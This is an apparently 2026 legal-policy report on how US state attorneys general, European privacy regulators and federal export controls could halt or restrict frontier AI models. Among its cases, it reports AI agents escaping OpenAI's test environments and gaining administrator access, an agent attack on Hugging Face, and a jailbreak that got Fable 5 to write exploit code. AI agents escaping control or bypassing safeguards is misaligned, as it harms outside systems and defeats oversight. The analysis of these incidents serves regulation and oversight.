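New York has a rough equivalent in section 63(12) of its Executive Law, which lets the Attorney General seek an injunction against repeated or persistent illegality in business. "Repeated" includes illegal conduct that affects more than one person, so one unlawful launch might qualify. But the section refers to stopping the "continuance" of illegal activity, which fits a model already on sale better than one not yet on sale.

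### Unfair exposure to injury

Unlike the other theories, an unfairness claim doesn't depend on something the company said. The state would argue that the launch is likely to cause serious injury that people can't avoid. The claim would apply even to a company that had published its failed tests and promised nothing.

A company can be responsible for harm that criminals commit with its help, which strengthens the government's case. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a hotel chain argued that hackers, not its poor security, had injured its customers. The appeals court let the FTC's claim proceed because the harm was foreseeable. A developer whose own tests show that its model assists hackers would have trouble arguing that such an attack was unforeseeable.

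The word "likely" fits catastrophic risk less well. A 1% chance of a $10 billion cyberattack has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $100 million, but most people would call only the second loss likely. Under FTC policy, a significant risk of concrete harm can be enough. But in 2016 a federal appeals court suspended an FTC data security order against the medical laboratory LabMD, partly because it doubted that "likely" could cover a low probability.

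Evidence about that probability would be hard to find a week before a launch. Experts could show that the model answers dangerous questions, but they would disagree about how many people would ask, how many of those could carry out an attack and whether other models already give the same help. The judge would also have to weigh benefits the company cited, such as faster medical research. The state would have a better case if the harm were smaller but nearly certain. For example, it wouldn't need to predict a catastrophe if tests showed that a model regularly broke into other companies' computers while doing routine work.

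Federal unfairness law also requires injury to consumers, and the victims of a cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer. California's law is more flexible because it covers unfair business practices generally. But California courts have used several different tests for unfairness in consumer cases, so the Attorney General couldn't be sure which one a judge would apply.

### The FTC's AI orders

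The FTC has brought most of its AI cases after a product was in use. Its strongest remedy has been to make companies delete models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, agreed in 2021 to delete face recognition models it developed with users' photos, after the FTC accused it of misleading users. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to delete algorithms built with data it had collected from children without proper parental consent, and paid $1.5 million.

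Deletion would be a much bigger threat than a fine to a developer that had spent $135 million on a training run. But these cases concerned how the companies obtained their data, not what the models could do. The companies also agreed to the orders, so the cases don't establish that the FTC could force an unwilling developer to delete a frontier model.

In its case against Rite Aid, the FTC came closer to banning the use of AI. It alleged that the pharmacy chain's face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In December 2023, Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance in its stores for five years. The FTC could cite years of false alarms, but there is no such record for an unreleased model.

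The Rytr case is a better guide to how the FTC might treat a dangerous capability. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce detailed customer reviews from a few words of instruction. In September 2024, the FTC accused the company of giving people the means to deceive consumers, and Rytr agreed to stop offering the feature. Two of the five commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who objected to punishing a company because someone might misuse its tool.

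Ferguson later became chairman. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of earlier FTC orders that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the commission reopened the Rytr order and set it aside, concluding that the original complaint had not alleged a violation of the FTC Act. The same reasoning would count against blocking a frontier model on the grounds that its users might build weapons. The FTC can still pursue false safety claims, and a later commission could change course, but a state attorney general is currently a more plausible plaintiff than the FTC in a suit to stop a launch.

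### State cases against products already on sale

State attorneys general have also mostly acted after harm became public. In early January 2026, people on X were using xAI's chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real women and children so that they appeared undressed. The California Attorney General opened an investigation on 14 January, the same day X announced new limits on the feature, and two days later sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop producing the images. By then, people had used the feature for weeks. Such a letter warns a company that a suit may follow, but it isn't a court order.

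On 15 October, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. They accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults, according to WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that they want penalties and court-ordered safeguards. The lawsuits could change how OpenAI offers ChatGPT without preventing it from training or releasing a new model.

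Forty attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy of Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users talk to chatbot companions. The company had restricted some features for minors, and the states worried that a buyer could reverse the change (Illinois Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Similarly, if a frontier developer sold its models, the buyer might not be bound by the developer's promises unless a court order or a contract also covered the buyer.

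The New York Attorney General's office has had an AI unit since November 2026. The unit exists mainly to enforce the RAISE Act, but the office can also use section 349 against misleading safety claims. A unit that already reads safety frameworks and risk summaries would be better placed to sue before a launch than lawyers new to those documents.

### Suits over training and testing

Consumer protection law has trouble reaching a model that no customer has used. A company that trains a model without telling the public hasn't misled anyone, and if it uses the model only internally, it may not injure any consumers either. The government has to find a misleading public statement, such as one about how the company tests its models, or show that the internal work endangers outsiders.

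The California Attorney General's Office is trying both in its suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November. The office alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were under strict control, but deliberately removed safeguards from the models it was testing and missed signs that agents had escaped. The agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. According to Xinhua, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged 80 or more losses of control to investigators after publicly disclosing 27.

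The UCL suits this case better than the FTC Act would, because a business practice can be unlawful or unfair in California even if it doesn't involve selling anything to consumers. The state has added a claim for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights the community shares. Attorney General Rob Bonta compared AI models with cars and toys, which companies also aren't allowed to test dangerously. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major lab has found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

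If California wins, a judge could order OpenAI to isolate its test environments, monitor its agents properly or suspend certain experiments until it does. That would restrict internal development. But California sued four months after an actual attack, so the case wouldn't necessarily help regulators act against a company whose models had not yet escaped.

Florida has asked for a broader order. On 28 September, Attorney General James Uthmeier moved for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reported that the motion relies on incidents such as the Hugging Face attack and an agent's access to an Australian government health portal. It also relies on OpenAI's public support for slowing down: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." No ruling had been reported by early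 December.

The motion combines this request to halt development with several about ChatGPT, including a ban on use by minors in Florida. The ChatGPT requests fit consumer protection law better, because Florida can cite users, marketing and alleged injuries within the state. A halt to development would affect work in California and customers everywhere. The judge might well grant some of the protections for children but refuse to stop OpenAI from training new models.

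In the most ambitious suit, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). They want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence about future catastrophe comes from the companies themselves. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. These statements make it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but a forecast about AI in general doesn't prove that a particular company's training run is likely to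 injure anyone.

Unlike the Attorney General, the groups must also show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court let an organization meet this requirement by showing that it had diverted staff time to counter the practice it was challenging. The groups may be able to do the same if they can show staff work other than preparing the lawsuit.

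Even a sympathetic judge would have to write an order precise enough for a company to follow. In 2018, the appeals court in the LabMD case threw out the FTC's order because the order required a reasonable security program without specifying what the company had to do. An order to train no model without "independent guardrails" could fail for the same reason. To avoid that, a judge might appoint an expert or require a named test before a training run could continue. The judge would then be making technical decisions that neither California's nor New York's legislature has given to a regulator.

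## European data protection orders that paused AI training and launches

Privacy regulators in Europe have made companies take a chatbot offline or stop training on certain data, sometimes within days. They acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. The GDPR governs the processing of personal data, meaning almost anything a company does with information about an identifiable person, including collecting their posts and training a model on them.

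A company can break the GDPR during training, even if it never releases the model. Regulators who rely on the GDPR therefore avoid the dispute over whether the AI Act's withdrawal power covers unreleased models. But the GDPR applies to a company with no establishment in the EU only if the company offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behavior.

### How a privacy regulator can stop processing

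Article 58 of the GDPR lets a national data protection authority order a company to bring its processing of personal data into line with the law. The authority can also limit or ban the processing, temporarily or permanently. It doesn't need a court's permission, and a company that ignores the order risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

A company with its main European establishment in one member state deals mostly with that state's authority, known as the lead authority. For many large American technology companies, this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). Before the lead authority adopts a decision, it must send a draft to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If a company has no establishment in the EU, each member state's authority can act against it within that state.

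Under Article 66 of the GDPR, a national authority that sees an urgent need to protect people's rights can impose measures on its own territory for up to three months without first consulting the other national authorities. It can then ask the European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, for an urgent binding decision. Norway did this in 2023 over Meta's targeted advertising. About 15 weeks after Norway's order, the board told the Irish regulator to ban the practice across the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

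If the DPC considers a matter urgent, it can also ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit processing under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 20 March 2023, a data breach at OpenAI exposed ChatGPT users' personal data and chat queries. Ten days later, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, signed an urgent order under Article 58 of the GDPR. The order's grounds, as listed in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023), were that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training on that data, gave out false information about people, and did not check users' ages.

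The order limited ChatGPT's processing of data about people in Italy and took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. The company had no recognized establishment in the EU at the time, so the Garante could act alone.

OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine measures and offered to suspend the limit once OpenAI had completed the first seven, due by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish a privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask Italian users their age. It also had to change its legal basis for training on users' data from its contract with them to either their consent or its own legitimate interest. None of the measures expressly required it to retrain or delete a model. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the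 order. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reported that OpenAI had added an opt-out form and made its privacy policy more visible.

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that had gained millions of downloads within days, according to Garante Privacy (2026). On 28 January 2025, it asked the two companies behind the service for information. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

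Italy's ban on DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). It has lasted much longer than the ChatGPT order because DeepSeek did not negotiate terms for lifting it. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model, so Italians could still run it on their own machines or use it through another company.

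### The fine that a Rome court annulled

The Garante's investigation of OpenAI continued after ChatGPT came back. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026.

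The Tribunale di Roma (2026) decided only that the Garante was the wrong authority. On 15 February 2024, the Irish regulator had recognized OpenAI's new Dublin subsidiary as its establishment in the EU. The judge accepted that the Garante had properly opened its case in January, but held that the Garante should have transferred it to Ireland in February. The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations completed before then. The judge rejected this, relying on a 2019 European Data Protection Board opinion that responsibility for a case can change until an authority makes its final decision.

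The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, as the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stressed in a commentary reported in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). The case also did not concern the emergency order of 2023, but the Garante could not simply repeat that order today. It would probably have to use the urgency procedure, which the judge named as one of the exceptions to the lead authority's role, and its ban would then expire after three months unless the board intervened.

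The ruling makes a frontier developer's choice of European office more important, because opening one can move most of the developer's cases to a single regulator, even during an investigation.

### The Irish case over Grok

On 7 May 2024, X began using its European users' public posts to train Grok, which its sister company xAI develops. X did not offer a dedicated opt-out until mid-July, and a technical mistake kept that opt-out from reaching all users immediately. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked X to stop and to postpone the next version of Grok, but X refused both requests.

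The DPC then went to the High Court under section 134. The Irish Times' *Irish watchdog takes court action against Twitter over AI user data concerns* (2024) reported the case on 6 August, and Ms Justice Leonie Reynolds heard it on 8 August. X wanted more time to prepare its defense, but RTÉ's *Social media platform X to pause using European user data* reported that the judge would not adjourn the case without "a certain form of undertaking", a formal promise to the court. X undertook that from the next morning it would stop processing the posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August.

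It was the first time any lead authority had taken such action, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). On 4 September, X made the undertaking permanent and said it had already deleted the data. The DPC agreed to end the case with no further order, according to the Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024). X denied throughout that it had broken the law, and the court never ruled on whether it had.

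The case did not delay Grok-2, which xAI released on 13 August, five days after the hearing (xAI, *Grok-2 Beta Release*, 2024). The DPC had claimed that X trained the next version of Grok on Europeans' data, but the undertaking covered the posts, not a model already trained on them. The DPC had also sued only X's Irish company, not xAI. The DPC opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025 (Data Protection Commission, 2025).

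### Meta's pause and the Cologne ruling

The DPC has also delayed AI products without going to court. In June 2023, Google postponed the European launch of Bard after the DPC said it had not received enough information about the chatbot. Bard launched in the EU a month later.

Meta's pause lasted much longer. The company planned to start training its models on 26 June 2024, using public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. The privacy group noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) pressed Meta to wait. On 14 June, Meta agreed to pause its plans across the EU and EEA, although no authority had issued an order.

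During the pause, the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on how the GDPR applies to AI models. The board adopted the opinion in December 2024. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Meta gave users clearer notices and a better way to object, and added steps to remove identifying details from the data and filter the models' output. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would start training on 27 May.

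A German consumer organization, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction. The court refused on 23 May, four days before the planned start. It took the preliminary view that Meta could rely on legitimate interest, a legal basis under the GDPR. To use it, a company must show that it needs the data for a lawful purpose and that people's own interests don't outweigh that purpose. The judges gave weight to the posts already being public and to users' ability to object. They also found no breach of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, which restricts how those companies combine personal data from different services.

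Hamburg's data protection authority had started an urgency procedure that could have barred Meta for three months from training on Germans' data. It dropped the procedure after the Cologne ruling, and Meta began training on schedule. The plaintiffs could still bring a full case, but a ruling in their favor would come long after Meta had trained on the data.

### Promises secured in late 2026

In November 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked X to stop training on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), citing POLITICO, reported on 17 November that X had suspended the practice.

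The Data Protection Commission secured a wider commitment on 4 December, before the training had begun. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read with a user's permission, and the people who had written to that user might never have known. The commission announced in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that the unnamed companies had promised not to do this.

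Other cases have not yet led to a pause. The Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry in February into the sexualized Grok images that California was already investigating, but opening an inquiry does not suspend a product.

The companies in these cases face different consequences if they go back on what they agreed or ignore what an authority ordered.

| Case | What holds or held the company back | Consequence of resuming too early |
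|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | The Garante's order | A fine |
| DeepSeek in Italy, since 2025 | The Garante's order | A fine, if Italy can collect it |
| X's posts and Grok, since 2024 | An undertaking to the High Court | Contempt of court |
| Meta's training, 2024–25 | A voluntary pause | The DPC would have had to start a case |
| Grok Bot, 2026 | A voluntary suspension | The DPC would have to start a case |
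| Private messages, 2026 | Promises to the DPC | The DPC would have to start a case |

### Why the regulators could act quickly

The evidence was easy to get because anyone who opened ChatGPT in March 2023 could see that it lacked a proper privacy notice and an age check. The GDPR also requires companies to be able to show that they comply, so the Garante did not have to work out how OpenAI had trained its models. By contrast, an authority worried about biological weapons would need to test the model or obtain the company's own test results.

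The authorities could also act before finishing their investigations. The Garante imposed its limit on ChatGPT before negotiating, and the Irish judge secured X's undertaking without ruling on whether X had broken the law. The undertaking came two days after the first report of the Irish case, but by then X and the DPC had already corresponded at length and the training had been going on for three months.

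X probably also lost little by giving in. It told the court that it had used less than 0.001% of its European users' public posts to train Grok, so it could give up that data without much damage to the model, whereas postponing Grok-2 would have lost it time against its competitors.

### Why the powers are a poor fit for dangerous models

The developer of a model that can help someone make a biological weapon may have obeyed every rule in the GDPR. A regulator could probably find some personal data in the model's training set, since almost any large collection of web pages contains names. But if the regulator used a flawed privacy notice to block the model when its real concern was biological weapons, the developer could fix the notice or argue in court that the regulator was using its power for a purpose the law doesn't allow.

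A privacy regulator would have a much better case if the danger itself involved personal data. For example, if a developer's agents broke into another company's systems during testing and copied its customer records, the regulator could investigate whether the developer had taken proper precautions and order it to stop the tests.

These orders and pauses also have limited geographical reach. The Garante's order left OpenAI free to serve the rest of the world, and Meta paused only its use of European posts. To avoid a delay, a developer could leave Europeans' data out of a training run or replace it with licensed or machine-generated text, and the model might be just as capable.

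Article 36 is one of two parts of the GDPR that could have more effect on a model. It requires a company to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing if its assessment shows a high risk to people's rights that it has not reduced. The authority then has up to eight weeks to give advice, or 14 in complex cases, and can ban the processing. But the company carries out the assessment, so it can usually avoid the consultation by concluding that its safeguards are good enough.

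In its December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board accepted that an authority could also order a company to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed data, if that was proportionate. Such an order could end a model's internal use as well as its sale. None of the authorities in these cases ordered erasure, and a developer would argue that deleting a small part of the training data was enough.

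Such orders may soon be harder to justify. In October 2026, EU member states backed a change to the GDPR that would make it easier to use personal data for AI. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), the change creates "massive loopholes for AI". If it becomes law, it will weaken the argument that a company had no legal basis for training, which was one of the Garante's main objections to ChatGPT in 2023.

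## Federal export controls and requests to hold back a model

In June 2026, the US government kept two companies' newest frontier models from most of their intended users, although Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. It used export control law to make Anthropic cut off access to its model three days after release. Two weeks later, it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before launch, and OpenAI agreed. These two steps affected customers everywhere, whereas the European privacy orders had left companies free to serve the rest of the world.

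### The voluntary scheme of 2 June

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created a review that companies could decline. Section 3 provides for classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The state laws classify models by the computation used in training, whereas the order classifies them by their ability to carry out cyberattacks, so it would not cover a model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking.

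A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. The developer may then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". It may also work with officials to choose those partners, which might include companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public could wait longer.

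Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot base a license requirement on section 3, but the order preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The order also creates no right that a company could enforce against the government. So the Commerce Department could demand a license under export law ten days later without contradicting the text.

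Even this mild scheme nearly failed. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House called off a signing ceremony in May about three hours before it was due to start. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had telephoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on the industry's fear that a voluntary review would become licensing. The May draft allowed up to 90 days of early access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version added a consulting role for the Secretary of Commerce.

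### Anthropic's three days on the market

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked risky cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organizations doing defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration learned of the report and, according to Sacks, asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks says Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes his account.

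Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. The letter required a license before any foreign national, including those on Anthropic's own staff, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply.

The letter exempted US citizens and permanent residents, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A company selling access online may know a customer's email address and payment card, but neither shows whether a customer in the US is a citizen or a student on a visa. Many requests also come through software that business customers have built on the model, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that the restriction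 could apply to those requests too. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

An order about foreigners thus had the same effect as a recall. A similar order might have less effect in the future, because a developer could check its users' nationality and keep serving Americans.

### The reasons on each side

Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a reluctant last resort. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". Anonymous sources also mentioned a fear that a China-linked group might use the bypass to reach Mythos, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats that motive as unconfirmed.

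On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. The company considered the bypass narrow. It later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. It also argued that no developer can make a model immune to such bypasses, so withdrawing every model with one narrow bypass would halt new releases across the industry.

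Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the reported bypass added little danger. According to the company, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But the government may have worried less about those particular flaws than about what else the same technique could get the model to do. Anthropic had predicted that someone would probably find a much broader bypass eventually. If officials had evidence that the Amazon technique was a step toward one, they did not publish it.

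The government's history with Anthropic makes its motive harder to judge. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and the company was fighting the designation in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export control, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. An outsider could reasonably suspect that the control was punishment, and the letter contains nothing that would confirm or rule that out.

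### The terms of return

On 26 June, Commerce relaxed the restriction to let around 100 organizations use Mythos 5 again. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that the original order had affected the NSA, which had been using the model.

On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web reported that in exchange, Anthropic promised to watch for and fix security problems, tell the government about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

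Anthropic separately committed to give officials early access to future models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. His description sounds much more like product licensing than an export dispute.

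### Whether using a model is an export

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use to tell one company privately that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The bureau doesn't have to propose a rule and take comments first. It has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national.

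Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses and users in a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It fits badly because the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use and applied equally to civilians outside those countries, such as a nurse in France. The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. This fits a model with rare hacking abilities better, but the government still has to identify something that the company exports.

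The model's weights are the clearest candidate for export controls. Sending them abroad is an export, and under the "deemed export" rule, so is releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. But Anthropic's customers only send prompts and get answers, and never receive the weights.

Rozenshtein considers whether the models' answers could count as controlled technology. The export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify. However, the letter named the models, not any particular kind of answer.

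Existing export controls may not cover remote access to a running model. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not count as releasing it, and export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if existing law already covered such access.

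Commerce could reply that enough access to a model amounts to a copy, because someone can send it a huge number of questions and train another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing it. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, although a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original source code from it. This close parallel weakens the government's case.

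The government's case is therefore fairly strong where foreign employees handle the weights and weak where ordinary customers use the model. The export rules would be harder to apply to open models, because the rules exempt software that is already widely available.

### The request to OpenAI

In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The administration was still building its testing framework and considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as Mythos.

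Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI began a preview of the model with about 20 companies on 26 June. The Information reported that chief executive Sam Altman had told staff the day before that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

No law required OpenAI to wait for this approval. Fortune (2026) reported that the company described the limit as voluntary and contrasted its position with Anthropic's. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the Anthropic shutdown, so it might have accepted some kind of staged launch anyway.

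But Lutnick also called Altman and warned him not to release the model publicly without approval from government agencies, according to Tom's Hardware. Twelve days earlier, Lutnick had signed the letter that took Anthropic's best models offline, and he could have sent OpenAI a similar one within hours. OpenAI could either accept a short preview, which would at least let some customers use the model, or risk a shutdown with no end date. It complied, but said publicly that it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default".

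The restriction ended on 9 July, after 13 days. The Commerce Department approved the launch after CAISI ran more tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*. Nobody outside the process knows what test result would have made the department refuse.

The review also covered only what customers could do with the model. A list of approved customers could not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved a version of GPT-5.6 but came from OpenAI's internal testing.

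### From the unpublished framework to the Accord

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review. They finished on time, but the White House did not publish the result, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft.

In September, 28 organizations asked the president to make the White House AI framework public. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepted that some details might have to stay secret but argued that the government must disclose its standards and procedures. The signatories, who ranged from Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, also worried that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

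On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorized access to other systems, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures the company fixes any problems.

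These controls apply during training and after release, so the Accord covers an earlier stage than the June order. But the Accord gives the government no power over either stage. The auditor reports to the company's board, and no layer requires a company to pause during an audit. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves. The text, quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), says only that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws" later.

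A new Super Intelligence Force is responsible for the follow-up. The director of national intelligence chairs it, and one vice chair is Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who dissented in the Rytr case. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes its mandate as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Ferguson's seat might eventually matter because the FTC could treat a false claim to have met the Accord as deceptive, though it could not use the Accord to punish a company that openly ignored it.

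The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the companies and the White House announced the following schedule (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| By the end of | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own team to check that models are safe |
| December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
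| January 2027 | Bring minimum standards for those controls into force |
| January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to review compliance |

Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, launch a new model in January and receive the first audit in the summer without missing any of these deadlines.

### Speed, secrecy and the courts

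The export directive is the fastest power that any authority has used against a frontier model. Anthropic switched off two models on the evening the letter arrived, whereas the EU's ordinary route to a withdrawal would probably take at least 11 weeks. The penalties are also far more serious than those in the state laws. Willfully violating the export statute is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Commerce can also impose civil fines and bar a company from exporting.

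| | Export directive | Request to OpenAI | Order of 2 June | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage in 2026 | Three days after release | Before public release | Before release to trusted partners | Training and deployment |
| Time to take effect | Hours | Days | Only if the company takes part | Three months to the first deadlines |
| Published criteria | None | None | None, and the tests are classified | General headings |
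| Consequence of refusing | Fines, prison or an export ban | Possibly a directive | No legal penalty | No legal penalty |

Some secrecy is sensible when publishing the evidence would teach people how to get around a model's safeguards, but the secrecy around Lutnick's letter went well beyond that. The letter didn't mention cybersecurity, so even the company that had to comply could only guess what to fix. Other developers, who couldn't read the letter until Bloomberg published it, couldn't tell whether their own models might be treated the same way.

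The lack of criteria also meant that no one could check whether Commerce was treating companies alike. If the standard was the ability to find software flaws, Anthropic's tests suggested that several models still on sale met it. Commerce could instead have been judging companies on their willingness to cooperate, which would have had more to do with their relations with officials than with their models.

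Companies have less protection in court against export controls than against most federal agency decisions. Congress exempted export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary. A company can still claim that Commerce violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its statutory powers. Legion Legaltech sued in Washington on 23 June, arguing among other things that Fable and its outputs are informational materials. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide.

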